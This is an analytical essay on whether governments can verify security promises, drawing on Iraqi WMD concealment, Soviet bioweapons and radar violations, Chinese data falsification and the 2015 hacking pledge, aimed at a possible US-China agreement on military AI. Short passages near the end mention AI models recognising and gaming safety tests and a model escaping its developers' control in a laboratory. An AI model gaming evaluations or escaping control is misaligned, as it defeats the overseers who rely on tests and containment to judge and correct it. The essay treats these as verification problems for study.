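Iraq's leaders faced a dilemma. Each new admission proved that they had lied before, which made lifting the sanctions less likely, but continued denial also kept the sanctions in place. Officials told staff not to mention nerve gas over the radio, so that nobody would mistake the words for evidence of a weapon Iraq no longer had. This precaution backfired when American intelligence intercepted such orders, and Secretary of State Colin Powell played or quoted several of them to the Security Council in February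 2003 as proof of a cover-up.

The invasion began in March. Investigators found no stockpiles or active weapons programmes, though American forces recovered almost 5,000 chemical munitions left over from the 1980s between 2004 and 2011. Iraq had lost track of some of its old weapons, so even an honest declaration would have omitted them.

### What Saddam and his scientists believed

Saddam knew that the stockpiles were gone. "We have nothing; not even one screw," he told colleagues at a closed meeting in the late 1990s. A 2010 article in The Foreign Service Journal suggests that he thought the Americans must know this too, and that he counted on Russia and France to block a UN vote for war. He also expected the United States to be too busy in Afghanistan to invade.

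Saddam Hussein's scientists understood the dangers of lying better than he did. Jafar Dhia Jafar, a leader of the nuclear programme, wrote that "one cover-up led to another, and another", in a passage quoted in the blog post *Harrer on Iraqi WMD* (2020). Obeidi first assumed that he was hiding equipment so that the programme could restart, but by 1993 he had decided that the deceptions were mostly a reaction to foreign pressure. After the inspectors left, some scientists proposed new weapons work, but officials turned them down because it would break UN resolutions.

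Several of Saddam's senior officials did not believe his denials, and for months after the war some still thought there might be weapons somewhere, although none had seen any. Agencies and generals in a coup-proofed state learn only what the ruler wants them to know, so each could reasonably suppose that another had the weapons.

### Was Saddam bluffing Iran?

Little evidence supports the popular explanation that Saddam disarmed but kept the world guessing to deter Iran. Helfont reports that scholars have found no trace of this strategy in millions of pages of records, and that an Iraqi general who had spoken of "deterrence by doubt" later withdrew the claim. A bluff would also have required Iraq to hint that it had weapons, but it spent a decade denying it. Some UN inspectors had suggested in 1992 that Saddam did not want to look weak, and the idea spread after 2003, when he told an FBI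 interrogator that he feared an Iranian invasion.

*Sanctions with Inspectors* offers a stronger rival explanation, that Iraq stopped cooperating because it concluded that the United States would punish it whatever it did. Secretary of State Madeleine Albright said in 1997 that disarmament alone should not end the sanctions, and in 1998 Congress made Saddam's removal official policy. Saddam told his advisers that they could have sanctions with inspectors or sanctions without them. The chapter criticises Braut-Hegghammer for blaming Iraqi mismanagement too much, and finds that fear for the regime's safety mattered most in the later years.

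These explanations fit different periods.

| Period | What Iraq did | What best explains it |
|---|---|---|
| 1991 | Hid programmes, then secretly destroyed weapons | Fear of attack and, at first, hope of keeping a nuclear option |
| 1995–1998 | Handed over archives but resisted searches of security bodies | Protection of Saddam's guards, and fading hope of sanctions relief |
| 2002–2003 | Opened sites, including a presidential palace | The threat of invasion; the remaining gaps came from lost evidence and reluctant staff |

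Coup-proofing made the original lie much harder to correct, because the people who could explain it were the ones Saddam least wanted foreigners to meet. It did not cause the lie, since Kamel chose to conceal the programmes before inspectors had asked anything about Saddam's guards. The theory that regime security always comes first does not easily explain the last period. With an army on his border, Saddam let inspectors into places he had closed to them for years, but by then the United States did not believe him.

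### Is Xi coup-proofing the Chinese army?

China does not have Iraq's system. Xi has bodyguards but no Republican Guard, and the main armed police force, like the army, has answered to the Central Military Commission since 2018. Svolik's 2012 book used China as an example of regular, institutional changes of leader. Wuthnow's study of the purges found that concern for readiness explained them better than a wish to secure power, which is another reason not to treat every dismissal as coup-proofing.

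China's army, the PLA, has largely policed itself. In *PLA Autonomy and the Chinese Military Purges* (2026), Phillip Saunders of the US National Defense University describes a tacit bargain in which the Party left military matters to the PLA in return for political loyalty. Uniformed political commissars and discipline inspectors monitored the army, and secrecy about military affairs gave it power over other institutions. Saunders thinks the purges may have ended this bargain, and he sets out four ways Xi could now control the army. The effects on an AI promise in the last column are inferences from his account.

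| Model | Saunders's assessment | Likely effect on an AI promise |
|---|---|---|
| Younger generals in the same structure | Perhaps more compliant, but Xi must choose from a "somewhat dirty pool" | A single chain of command could still pass the order down |
| Closer political supervision inside the army | Xi tried it in 2016, and the monitors were probably corrupted | More reports reach Xi, but the monitors may again protect those they watch |
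| Constant transfers and purges | Officers cannot learn their jobs, and frightened generals might turn on Xi | Few commanders stay long enough to apply the rule |
| Outside agencies, such as the Ministry of State Security, watch the army | Common in autocracies but so far off the table in China | Xi gains a second source on compliance, but also the rivalries seen in Iraq |

Saunders expects some mixture of younger generals and modestly stronger supervision, and doubts that any of the four options will solve the problem. That mixture would probably do the least harm to an AI agreement. Under the outside-agency model, which would be the most like Iraq's, a foreign inspector who asked how the army used AI might uncover how the Ministry of State Security spied on the army.

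Purges can also damage the informal ties that hold a divided organisation together. The Party calls personal factions "mountaintops", after the separate mountain bases its guerrilla commanders once held. Nye (2026), in *The Mountaintop Mirage*, argues that Xi's attack on these networks cannot produce the force he wants. The networks can shelter corruption, but they can also let an officer in one service ask a former colleague in another how a system really works. Without those contacts, a rule on military AI that covers the navy, the air force and the regional commands would depend more on formal reports. Yang (2026), in *Elite Fragmentation and Anxiety in the PLA*, expects Xi to value loyalty above competence when he fills the CMC's empty seats, which would make those reports less useful.

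### What would an inspector see in a military data centre?

An inspector checking a promise about military AI might ask how many specialised chips a data centre holds, which programs it has run and who approved their use. At a Chinese military site, the answers could reveal which commands share intelligence, how target data travels between them and where the network is weakest. Even a list of such sites would be valuable to an enemy. Some Iraqi officials had worried that declaring their old weapons plants would give the Americans a list of bombing targets, and the strikes of December 1998 made that fear seem reasonable.

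Partial access is also harder to arrange at a data centre than at a missile factory, because the same machines can do unrelated jobs. If the army ran its targeting software on computers that also searched officers' messages for signs of disloyalty, inspecting the targeting software could expose the surveillance. No public evidence shows that China does this, but Xi would have to consider the risk and might refuse access for that reason alone. Inspectors could limit what they check, for example to the chips and not what runs on them, and technical methods might one day confirm a narrow fact without revealing the rest.

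Democracies guard such sites too. The United States would hardly let Chinese officials into the National Security Agency's data centre in Utah. When Congress put the Chemical Weapons Convention into American law in 1998, it allowed the president to refuse a surprise inspection that might threaten national security, even though the treaty gives members no general right to refuse one. An American president protects secrets from foreign enemies, while a ruler like Saddam also has to keep them from his own generals, so a guarantee against espionage may reassure the president but not the ruler. The two refusals look the same from outside, though, so if Beijing turned inspectors away from a military data centre, Washington could not infer that it was cheating, since Washington would probably do the same.

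## Does the ruler know whether his own state is complying?

If Beijing kept foreign inspectors out of its military data centres, Washington would have to rely on Xi's assurance that the army was following the rules on AI. Xi would be relying on officers who have watched dozens of colleagues disappear and may be afraid to report violations. A badly informed ruler can unknowingly break an agreement and deny it in good faith.

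### The dictator's dilemma

The economist Ronald Wintrobe gave this problem its usual name in *The Dictator's Dilemma* (2012), a chapter first printed in 1998. A dictator can force people to praise him, but he cannot find out whether they mean it, and the more they fear him, the less they will tell him. In December 1989, the Romanian dictator Nicolae Ceaușescu was visibly astonished when a crowd that his officials had assembled in Bucharest jeered his speech, four days before he was executed.

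*Is there really a dictator's dilemma?* (2025) presents a formal model in which the ruler faces the dilemma when repression is so heavy that neither he nor his opponents can tell how popular he is. Opponents who don't know how much support they have may be slow to rebel, which helps the ruler but not a foreign government that needs to know whether his army is obeying him.

Wintrobe was writing about the loyalty of subjects, but officials who report facts to the ruler face the same fear. Suppose an officer knows that his unit has broken a rule. Confessing would do him 2 units of harm. Hiding the breach would do him 10 if the ruler found out and none otherwise. He does better to confess only if the chance of discovery is above 20 per cent. If a purge makes bad news more dangerous to deliver, so that confessing does him 5 units of harm, that threshold rises to 50 per cent.

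The numbers are invented, but they illustrate how a purge can either encourage or discourage honesty. If the purge also raised the penalty for hiding a breach to 25, the threshold would fall back to 20 per cent. The effect depends largely on whether officers believe their colleagues were purged for telling the truth or for concealing it. The ruler can also encourage honesty by raising the chance of discovery, which requires a source of information that the officer does not control.

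### Growth figures and electricity

China's leaders have long judged local officials partly by economic growth, which gives those officials a reason to exaggerate it. *Juking the Stats?* (Wallace 2014) tests for this by comparing provinces' reported GDP with their electricity production. The two normally move together, but only GDP gets much public attention. The gap between them widened in years when a province's leadership changed, which is when good figures matter most to officials' careers.

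Growth targets seem to have a similar effect. Very few provinces report growth below their target and many report growth just above it, according to Good Authority's *Here's why it matters*. Some may have worked harder to reach their target. But according to a leaked American diplomatic cable, Li Keqiang, who later became premier, smiled about the "man-made" GDP figures of the province he then governed.

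China's leaders know that some of their figures are wrong. The damage looks modest at the national level, since CSIS's *Measurement Muddle* found that official GDP was suspiciously smooth but not radically higher than most outside estimates. Thornton recounts in *Seeking Truth and Hiding Facts* that Xi warned in 2013 against ranking officials on GDP growth alone.

Personal connections can also correct official reports. Jiang and Wallace (2017), in *Informal Institutions and Authoritarian Information Systems*, estimated how much growth each locality had fabricated and found that informal channels can stand in for formal ones inside the Chinese state. Wallace's later work found that local officials with personal ties to higher leaders were less likely to falsify figures. If the same is true of the army, Xi's attack on its factions could cut off one way that bad news reaches the top.

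### The harvest of 1958

The worst Chinese case began in 1958, when Mao Zedong launched the Great Leap Forward, a campaign to industrialise rapidly. *Information Distortion in Hierarchical Organizations* (Fan, Xiong and Zhou, 2016) describes how local officials competed to please him by announcing record harvests. In June a commune in Henan province claimed a wheat yield equal to about 15 tons a hectare. By September officials in Guangdong claimed about 450 tons of rice a hectare, some 60 times what Chinese farmers harvest today.

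All 22 provinces in the data overstated the harvest, from 13 per cent in Jilin to 308 per cent in Shandong. Leaders in Beijing knew of some exaggeration. In November Tan Zhenlin, the vice-premier in charge of agriculture, allowed for it when he told Mao that the national harvest would be 425 million tons, or 375 million at worst. A later recalculation put it at 200 million. *Communes and the Agricultural Crisis in China* (1962) records that the government eventually cut its published figure from 375 million to 250 million. The revised figure was still a quarter too high.

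Mao and his colleagues began to worry about what to do with the surplus, and at Mao's suggestion the country planted about 10 per cent less land with grain in 1959. The harvest fell by 15 per cent that year, while the state took 14.5 per cent more grain from the villages. The table assumes that the state took 60 million tons in 1958, a round number close to the real one.

| Million tons | 1958, as Beijing believed | 1958, in fact | 1959, in fact |
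|---|---|---|---|
| Harvest | 375 | 200 | 170 |
| Taken by the state | 60 | 60 | 69 |
| Share taken | 16% | 30% | 40% |
| Left in the villages | 315 | 140 | 101 |

A government that believed the figures in the first column could take more grain in 1959 and think it was being moderate. China's net grain exports that year were 4.16 million tons, the highest of the 1950s and 1960s. Fan and colleagues estimate that the famine killed about 4 million people in 1959 and 10 million in 1960.

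Mao had already forced senior colleagues who doubted his plans to confess their mistakes. In 1959 the defence minister, Peng Dehuai, wrote to him criticising the false harvest figures, and Mao purged him. Local officials went on reporting large harvests and hid the deaths. They also had almost no chance of being caught. The government had closed the private grain markets, so it could not detect a shortage from rising prices, and the newspapers printed only successes. Leaders toured the countryside, but local officials usually staged what they saw. The national statistics bureau had no local offices, and its director advised provincial bureaus to report whatever pleased their leaders and keep the true figures in case Beijing asked for them.

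Fan and colleagues tested whether Beijing was really unaware of the famine by comparing how much grain the central government moved out of each province with how much provincial officials sold back to hungry villages. By 1959 the provinces were selling back more grain where the famine was worse, but Beijing did not begin to favour the worst-hit provinces until 1961. Provincial officials therefore seem to have known about the famine well before the central government did.

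Another reading is that Mao knew about the deaths and accepted them for the sake of industrialisation. A few reports of shortages reached Beijing in 1959, and the central government told the provinces to solve the problem themselves. Fan and colleagues reply that Mao's power rested on the peasants and that he reversed the policy once he understood its results. In late 1960 he asked his bodyguards to visit their home villages and tell him what they saw, which suggests that he no longer trusted his officials. But Mao was partly responsible for his ignorance, because he had punished the people who might have informed him.

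### Germ weapons after the 1972 ban

The Soviet germ-weapons programme began with the rulers deceiving foreigners, unlike the Great Leap, in which subordinates deceived the ruler about something he wanted to succeed. In April 1972 the Soviet Union signed the Biological Weapons Convention, which bans the development, production and stockpiling of such weapons. Britain's draft had provided for inspections, but the American and Soviet negotiators took them out. Leitenberg (2014), in *The Biological Weapons Program of the Soviet Union*, a statement submitted to the US Congress, dates the Soviet decision to expand the programme massively to the end of 1971, a few months before the signing. The programme grew to between 40 and 50 facilities. Seven or eight of its plants could together have begun producing thousands of tons of germ agents within a year of being ordered to.

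Few people in the Soviet biological weapons programme knew its full scope. Zilinskas (2016), in *The Soviet Biological Weapons Program and Its Legacy in Today's Russia*, writes that members of the Politburo and Central Committee and the army's General Staff made the decisions. Even managers at Biopreparat, the nominally civilian organisation that did much of the research, were not cleared to know about them. At one virus institute with a staff of about 4,200, some 30 people had clearance for the offensive work. According to his obituary in The Guardian (2001), Vladimir Pasechnik, who ran a Biopreparat institute in Leningrad, said that for a long time he did not know his work broke the treaty.

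Mikhail Gorbachev, who took power in 1985, agreed to deep cuts in nuclear and conventional weapons over his generals' objections. In November 1986 the Politburo began discussing the germ programme, listed in its papers as "Special Problems". It considered destroying the stockpiles and keeping the rest of the programme, but the destruction apparently did not start until late 1989. In October that year Pasechnik defected to Britain and described the programme.

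Soviet officials then argued about how much to admit. The journalist David Hoffman obtained many of their papers from the family of Vitaly Katayev, a Central Committee official, and published some online. *Cracking open the Soviet biological weapons system, 1990* (Hoffman, 2010) recounts that in January 1990 the Foreign Ministry suggested telling the West that Moscow was investigating a 1979 anthrax outbreak in the city of Sverdlovsk. The outbreak had happened downwind of a military germ laboratory, and Moscow had blamed tainted meat. Defence Minister Dmitri Yazov objected that exchanging information would contradict the claim that the Soviet Union had never had biological weapons, and the Foreign Ministry backed down the next day.

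On 14 May the British and American ambassadors formally protested. A day later, at Gorbachev's request, Lev Zaikov, the Politburo member responsible for military industry, sent him a memo about the programme. Hoffman considers the memo very selective and takes it as evidence that Soviet officials were lying to one another and to their president. When a Biopreparat colonel brought the official reply to the protest to Viktor Karpov, a deputy foreign minister, Karpov said he knew none of it was true.

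Gorbachev also misled foreigners himself. *The Dead Hand* (Hoffman 2011) quotes him telling Margaret Thatcher, the British prime minister, in June 1990 that the country had facilities in this field "but not quite in this direction". When US Secretary of State James Baker raised the subject in March 1991, Gorbachev asked whether it might all be fantasy. Leitenberg counts up to fifteen occasions between May 1990 and July 1991 on which Western leaders and officials pressed Gorbachev or his foreign minister, without success.

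How much Gorbachev knew is still disputed. Hoffman thinks his role before Zaikov's memo is unclear. Leitenberg believes that Politburo papers prove Gorbachev knew the programme was illegal, but also says that military officials habitually lied to him. Gorbachev's closest aide told Hoffman that the army had promised to close the programme and never did, according to the Wilson Center's *Book Discussion*. The aide had an obvious motive to blame the army. But Gorbachev also had nuclear treaties to negotiate and, from 1989, a collapsing state to hold together, so he may have known enough to lie abroad but lacked the strength to find out more.

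His successor, Boris Yeltsin, admitted the violation in 1992, ordered an end to the programme and promised to dismiss the officers who had run it, but they kept their jobs. By September the United States and Britain had concluded that the work was continuing, and they got Russia to promise access to its military laboratories. Russian negotiators then drew out the talks on access until they ended in 1996. Leitenberg thinks Yeltsin assumed that a decree would be enough and then lost interest. In 2014 three of the laboratories were still closed to foreigners.

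### The radar at Krasnoyarsk

The Soviet Union also broke the 1972 Anti-Ballistic Missile Treaty, this time with a radar that satellites could photograph. The treaty allowed new early-warning radars only on the edge of the country and facing outwards, because a radar in the interior could help to guide defensive missiles. In the 1980s the Soviet Union was building one near Krasnoyarsk, in the Siberian interior, that faced north-east across its own territory.

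Arms Control Wonk's *Krasnoyarsk* (2019) draws on a book by two former Soviet arms-control experts to explain why the Soviet Union built a radar where the treaty didn't allow it. A legal site in the Arctic would have been extremely difficult to build on, so Defence Minister Dmitri Ustinov and the General Staff chose a cheaper inland site, with the cover story that the radar tracked objects in space. By June 1986 the CIA had worked out what the radar was for and why it was there. That December Katayev acknowledged in an internal note that the radar contradicted the treaty.

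Yet in November 1987 Foreign Minister Eduard Shevardnadze and four other senior officials signed a memo on how to win concessions from Washington in return for dealing with the radar. In the memo, *Considerations on issues relating to “violations” of the ABM Treaty*, they answered the American complaint with one about an American radar in Greenland. In October 1989 Shevardnadze finally told the Soviet parliament that the station was "an open violation" of the treaty. He said the leadership had needed four years to "sort out matters", according to the Los Angeles Times' *Soviets Admit Radar Station Violated Pact*.

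In *The Glasnost tours*, Hoffman (2010) doubts Shevardnadze's claim that the leaders had taken time to learn the truth, since Shevardnadze had signed the memo two years earlier. A leader caught in a breach has good reason to plead ignorance. But information really could be kept from senior Soviet officials. In the same *Speech to the Plenary Session of the Supreme Soviet*, Shevardnadze (1989) said that he and Gorbachev, then junior members of the Politburo, had learned of the 1979 invasion of Afghanistan from the radio and newspapers.

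### Deceit by the top and deceit of the top

These cases differ in who was lying to whom.

| Case | Who caused the breach or falsehood | What the ruler knew | Deceit |
|---|---|---|---|
| Grain reports, 1958–1960 | Local and provincial officials | That the figures were inflated, but not by how much | Of the top |
| Germ weapons under Brezhnev | The Party leadership | That the programme existed and was expanding | By the top |
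| Germ weapons under Gorbachev | Earlier leaders, then officers who delayed closure | Enough to deny it, but perhaps not that the army was stalling | Both |
| Germ weapons under Yeltsin | Officers who ignored his decree | That the programme had existed, but little about what remained | Of the top |
| Krasnoyarsk radar | The defence minister and General Staff | The violation, by 1987 at the latest | By the top |

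Gorbachev gave up the radar because he wanted a treaty on nuclear weapons, but a ruler whose officials are deceiving him needs information before a reward like that can work. Foreign governments can supply some of it, as Britain and the United States did when they showed Soviet leaders what they had learned from Pasechnik. They can also learn something from the response, because a ruler who has seen the evidence can no longer plausibly claim ignorance. Gorbachev went on denying the programme. Yeltsin ordered the programme ended, but he left in charge the officers who had advised him to continue it.

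American presidents have had a similar problem. After Richard Nixon renounced germ weapons in November 1969, the FBI and the US Army, which had already been using a double agent to mislead Soviet intelligence, sent messages that the United States was secretly continuing its programme. The White House and the CIA learned of this only in 1971 and had it stopped. Leitenberg, who interviewed former Soviet officials, concludes that the messages did not influence Moscow's decision, but they show that a democratic leader's own agencies can also contradict his promise. Nixon's staff found out in less than two years, whereas the Soviet programme lasted about two decades after the ban.

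### What Beijing can learn about its AI companies

Chinese regulators know a good deal about public AI products. In April 2026 the Cyberspace Administration began a campaign against unregistered models, weak safety filters and poisoned training data. By July it had acted against more than 14,000 websites, apps and AI agents, according to Yicai's *中央网信办深入开展“清朗·整治AI应用乱象”专项行动第一阶段工作* (2026). Most of the campaign's sources of information do not depend on a company's honesty. Officials in the capital combined companies' self-checks with patrols, technical screening and outside leads, and the national agency opened a page for public complaints.

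The police also inspect AI companies, and on 6 December the Ministry of Public Security published the results of its 2026 inspections. *China's Police Found Training-Data Problems at Over 60% of the AI Firms* (Faisal, 2026) reports that more than 60 per cent of the inspected companies had problems with how they obtained, labelled or used training data, and that more than 200 AI services had failed to meet cybersecurity rules. The ministry did not say how many companies it had inspected, so the 60 per cent figure may not describe the whole industry. Sizov (2026), writing for the Ukrainian site Internetua, adds that one leading developer had not properly supervised the outside workers who label its data. The police also warned that they may treat a security policy as a sign of mismanagement if the company cannot prove it has carried the policy out.

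These results show widespread non-compliance, but also that Beijing found it and was willing to publish it. However, inspectors were looking at registered models and services. A company that trains a model for its own use has much less to file until it offers the model to the public, and some of the most serious accidents could happen before then.

Outsiders see little of what companies learn from their own safety tests. The research firm SemiAnalysis reviewed 857 models that nine leading Chinese developers released between 2021 and September 2026. Only 31 had published safety results that the firm could match to a particular model, and nine of those results were available by the day of release, according to China Economic Review's *Chinese AI firms only publish safety test results for 3.6% of models* (2026). At least four of the nine developers had signed the voluntary commitments of December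 2024, but the count includes models released before then. Companies may also have run tests and shown the results only to regulators.

Beijing is building its own tests. *China works on AI safety benchmark as regulators target large model risks* (Chen, 2026) describes a state-led effort to measure problems such as data leaks and false answers. These measurements are useful for chatbots, but they would not show whether a model could escape its developers' control, the kind of event the September agreement with Washington was meant to cover. Even an honest test may mislead, because Chinese models went within months from almost never recognising a test to doing so nearly as often as American ones, according to *Like US models, Chinese AI is learning to ‘game’ safety tests* (Chow, 2026).

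Companies have reasons both for and against being candid with the state. China's Supreme People's Court has said that the provider of a generative AI program is liable for harm only if it is at fault. Yablonskaya (2026), in *China AI Safety Regulation Monthly Monitor, Issue 2 (October 2026)*, notes that under the official commentary, developers owe more care as their systems become more autonomous. A company can use thorough tests to show that it took care. But if it records a danger and releases the model anyway, the record is evidence against it, so its lawyers may prefer less thorough testing.

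Local governments might help a company keep quiet. A mayor whose city has invested in an AI company would have the same interest in good news as the provincial leaders in Wallace's study. Figures on computing capacity could be too high or too low. Officials who want credit for building data centres have a reason to overstate capacity, while a company that got its chips in breach of American export rules has a reason to leave them out, especially if Beijing might pass the numbers to Washington.

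Beijing could apply Wallace's method by comparing the computing capacity that a company declares with the electricity it uses. State-owned companies run almost all of China's grid, and a large training run uses too much power to go unrecorded on their meters. The comparison would show the size of a run but not what the model could do, and some events leave even less evidence.

| Event | Who would know first | How Beijing could learn of it without a confession |
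|---|---|---|
| A public chatbot gives dangerous instructions | Users and the company | Patrols, complaints, its own tests |
| A company trains a model beyond an agreed limit | The company and the data centre | Electricity records, chip purchases |
| A model escapes control inside a laboratory | A few engineers | An informer, or unusual network traffic |
| An army unit lets software choose its targets | The unit | Inspectors, if they can read its computer records |

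### Would an officer tell Xi?

The last row of the table is the hardest for Xi. Yang argues that the safest course for the PLA's remaining commanders is to agree with Xi even when their professional judgement differs. They may avoid talking to one another too often, because investigators could see it as forming a clique, and may even send Xi distorted information to stay in favour. Yang wrote this less than three weeks after the fall of Zhang Youxia and was predicting officers' behaviour from their incentives, but the prediction fits Zhao's account of the nuclear experts who went quiet once the military's view had won.

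Xi has sources outside the chain of command. His one remaining colleague on the Central Military Commission, Zhang Shengmin, made his career by finding out what other officers were hiding. A separate count can also expose false reports. China's economic censuses lead to unusually large revisions of its data, according to the U.S.-China Economic and Security Review Commission, although they fall short of international standards. Similarly, a team from outside a regional command could list its AI systems and compare them with what the command had declared.

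If a targeting system records every approval, AI could also help by searching the records for an officer who approved hundreds of strikes in ten minutes and so cannot have considered them. Xi, unlike a foreign government, could order the army to hand over those records.

But the army's record with such checks is poor. Corruption in the Rocket Force went on for about eight years before Xi removed its commanders, although the army had discipline inspectors throughout. They look mainly for bribery and disloyalty, and few are likely to know how a targeting program works. Software can examine only the records it receives, and a unit willing to fake a report could fake a log too, unless the weapon sends its data straight to another agency. Because inspectors can end careers, an officer may be even less willing to tell them about an honest mistake, much as some Iraqi officials kept hiding documents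 after Saddam ordered them to cooperate.

Investigators also tend to look where something has already gone wrong, as they did when the Rocket Force's missiles proved faulty. A unit that let its software fire without human approval might show no sign of trouble, because it would react faster than its rivals and do better in exercises. Its commander could expect praise and perhaps promotion, and his superiors would have no obvious reason to ask how the unit had become so quick.

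## How has China kept earlier security promises under Xi?

Foreign governments cannot hear what Chinese officers tell Xi, but they can see what became of the promises he made or inherited. These include a pledge to stop commercial hacking, a halt to nuclear tests, a promise never to use nuclear weapons first, and a statement about disputed islands. China has also agreed to regular talks with the American military and then cancelled them. All of these promises, and some of the apparent breaches, predate the purges that began in 2023, so they are better evidence of Xi's intentions than of what a purged army can carry out.

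### The 2015 pledge on hacking

At the White House on 25 September 2015, Xi and President Barack Obama agreed that neither government would "conduct or knowingly support" the theft of trade secrets by hacking, which China had never admitted doing. The written version, quoted in the Congressional Research Service's *Chinese President Xi’s September 2015 State Visit*, covered only theft intended to give companies a competitive advantage, so it did not restrict ordinary spying on governments and armies. Xi's spoken version was broader. In the official transcript, the White House's *The President’s News Conference With President Xi Jinping of China* (2015), he rules out support for online theft of intellectual property without mentioning a commercial purpose. The two governments also agreed to hold a high-level dialogue twice a year and to set up a hotline.

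The promise not to hack for commercial gain required little of Washington, since Obama said the United States did not do so. It required more of Xi, who made it under pressure. A week before Xi's visit, Obama had told business leaders that he was preparing measures against China, and newspapers were reporting that these would include sanctions.

The best public evidence on what happened next is *Redline Drawn* (2016), in which the American security company FireEye reviewed 72 hacking groups that it suspected of working from China or in its interests. FireEye counted 262 successful break-ins between early 2013 and mid-2016, 182 of them into networks in the United States. The number of active break-ins fell from more than 70 in April 2014 to fewer than five in May 2016, according to FCW's *Chinese cyber espionage drops steadily, report says* (2016). That June, Reuters' *Chinese Economic Cyber-Espionage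 Plummets in U.S* (2016) reported that security executives and government advisers had concluded that China seemed to be keeping its word.

The timing does not fit that conclusion well, because the decline started more than a year before the pledge.

| Date | Event |
|---|---|
| February 2013 | FireEye publicly blames an army unit, Unit 61398, for years of theft from companies |
| May 2014 | The United States indicts five Chinese army officers for hacking |
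| Mid-2014 | Break-ins begin to fall |
| September 2015 | A further drop before Xi's visit, then the pledge |
| December 2015 | Xi moves the army's hackers into a new Strategic Support Force |
| May 2016 | Fewer than five active break-ins |

FireEye attributed the fall to American pressure, public exposure and Xi's overhaul of the army, and treated the pledge as one event among many. The timing of the indictments best matches the start of the decline. Xi's anti-corruption campaign was also under way, and FireEye expected it to end the unauthorised use of state resources, which would include army hackers' thefts for private customers. The Strategic Support Force was created too late to have started the decline, but it may have helped keep the numbers low.

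FireEye saw mainly its own customers' networks, so its count would miss hackers who moved to other targets or learned to hide better. It also could not see who used the stolen data. Between August 2015 and March 2016, for example, a Chinese group stole files on navigation software from an American technology company. Such software could help a missile designer or a commercial rival, but the theft would break the written pledge only if it was meant to help a company.

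### How a reshuffle can look like compliance

As the count fell, the hacking seems to have moved from the army to civilian agencies. American officials told reporters in late 2015 that the army's signals intelligence department was withdrawing from economic espionage, according to the Jamestown Foundation. In February 2016 another security company, CrowdStrike, described a "mission shift" towards China's civilian security ministries and saw no change in Beijing's intentions, The Christian Science Monitor reported. Two years later, an analysis in The Strategist, an Australian policy journal, found that the army's hackers were concentrating on military tasks. It found that the Ministry of State Security, China's main civilian intelligence agency, had taken over espionage from them and often exploited ambiguities in the pledge.

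An invented example shows how much such a change could distort the count. Suppose army hackers carry out 80 break-ins a month and outsiders notice three-quarters of them, or 60. The ministry's hackers carry out 20, more carefully, and outsiders notice a quarter, or five. The visible total is 65. The army then stops altogether, and the ministry triples its break-ins to 60, of which outsiders notice 15. The visible total has fallen by 77 per cent, but the real total by only 40 per cent. As investigators learn to recognise the ministry's methods, the visible total will rise again, even if the number of break-ins stays the same.

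The change also made a breach harder to prove. A soldier has no obvious military reason to steal a solar company's price list, but an intelligence officer who steals the design of an aircraft engine can claim it was for national security. The Washington think tank CNAS (2018) found fairly limited evidence of intrusions since 2015 that blatantly broke the pledge, and said the pledge's vague terms had created a grey zone.

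American officials also disagreed about whether China had kept the 2015 espionage agreement. In spring 2018, the US Trade Representative said China had violated it, in a report the Trump administration used to justify tariffs. That July, the State Department would say only that it was "monitoring" China's conduct (Mitchell, 2018, *State Dept. 'monitoring China's adherence' to '15 agreement on espionage*). By November, Rob Joyce, a senior official at the National Security Agency, was calling China "well beyond the bounds" of the agreement (The Washington Times, 2018).

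The most specific accusation came in December 2018, when the US Justice Department charged two members of the hacking group APT10. The department said they had worked with the Tianjin bureau of the Ministry of State Security and that the group had been active from about 2006 to 2018. Britain said China had also broken a similar promise to London, according to The Jakarta Post (2018). China denied the charges, and the two men have never stood trial. Britain's accusation carries more weight because Britain, unlike the Trump administration, had no trade war to justify. If the charges are right, the group kept operating throughout the months when China seemed to be complying.

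China most likely cut back its most conspicuous commercial theft, partly for its own reasons, while stealthier theft continued and later grew. According to The Cipher Brief, many observers suspected this early on, noting that China had never admitted to the earlier hacking and so could resume it without publicly reversing itself.

Turnover among Chinese officials does not explain the broken promise. Network break-ins fell while Xi was shaking up the army, and APT10 operated under three successive ministers of state security. The American side changed more abruptly. The Trump administration replaced the twice-yearly dialogue with a new one, which met in October 2017 and then lapsed as the trade dispute grew.

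### Did China test a nuclear weapon in 2020?

China exploded 45 nuclear devices between 1964 and 1996, then announced in July 1996 that it would stop. Two months later it signed the Comprehensive Nuclear-Test-Ban Treaty, which bans nuclear explosions of any size. The treaty is not in force because nine of the 44 states that must ratify it, including China and the United States, have not done so. China Daily's *Holding the line* (2026), an opinion piece for the thirtieth anniversary, praised the moratorium for its "restraint, reliability, and responsibility".

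On 6 February 2026 a senior American official, Thomas DiNanno, told a UN disarmament meeting in Geneva that China had secretly conducted a nuclear test on 22 June 2020 and was preparing tests with yields in the hundreds of tons of TNT. This was the first time the United States had directly accused China of breaking the test ban, according to *U.S. Accuses China of Nuclear Test, Preparations* (Liang, 2026).

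The organisation that monitors the ban could neither confirm nor dismiss the charge. Its head, Floyd (2026), said its sensors had picked up two very small seismic events, 12 seconds apart, at the time the Americans gave. The network can reliably identify explosions of about 500 tonnes of TNT or more, roughly 3 per cent of the Hiroshima bomb, and both events were far below that. NORSAR, a Norwegian seismology foundation, also detected a small signal from the region of Lop Nur, China's old test site. The wave pattern was consistent with an explosion, but an earthquake can look similar when only one good station records it.

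DiNanno alleged that China had hidden the test by decoupling, which means setting off a bomb in a large underground cavity so that less of the shock reaches the surrounding rock. A 2012 study by the US National Academies, which Liang cites, estimated that this could make an explosion in hard rock look 20 to 40 times smaller, so a 300-ton test would resemble one of 7.5 to 15 tons. Some experts think comparing tremors with recordings of old tests could reveal even smaller explosions at a known site, though proving what caused a tremor is harder than detecting it.

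Both governments have overstated their case or had reason to. China's ambassador in Vienna, Li Song, said on 11 February that the monitors had found nothing resembling a nuclear test, according to China's Foreign Ministry (2026). Floyd disclosed the two small events six days later. Trump had announced in October 2025 that the United States would resume testing "on an equal basis" with others, and an example of Chinese cheating would help justify that. But a State Department report had already raised concerns about Chinese activity in 2019. PISM's *Alleged Violation of Nuclear Tests Moratorium by China* (2026), from a Polish research institute, noted that no other government or intelligence service had confirmed the allegation.

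Inspectors could look for evidence at the site, but the treaty allows inspections only once it is in force. VCDNP (2026), a disarmament research centre in Vienna, adds that the years since 2020 have made the question harder to settle. In September 2026 the Wall Street Journal reported confidential talks between the US and China about China's arsenal and the suspected tests, according to Political Wire's *Trump Officials Press China On Suspected Nuclear Tests* (2026). CNN then reported that China itself had proposed reciprocal visits to nuclear facilities, according to CNA's *US and China discuss reciprocal visits to nuclear sites* (2026). The Chinese news site Guancha reported that the discussions were informal and that the two sides had agreed on nothing, but had mentioned test sites as well as laboratories. A government with something to hide at Lop Nur might still offer visits to a laboratory,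 so an offer that included the test site would be more informative.

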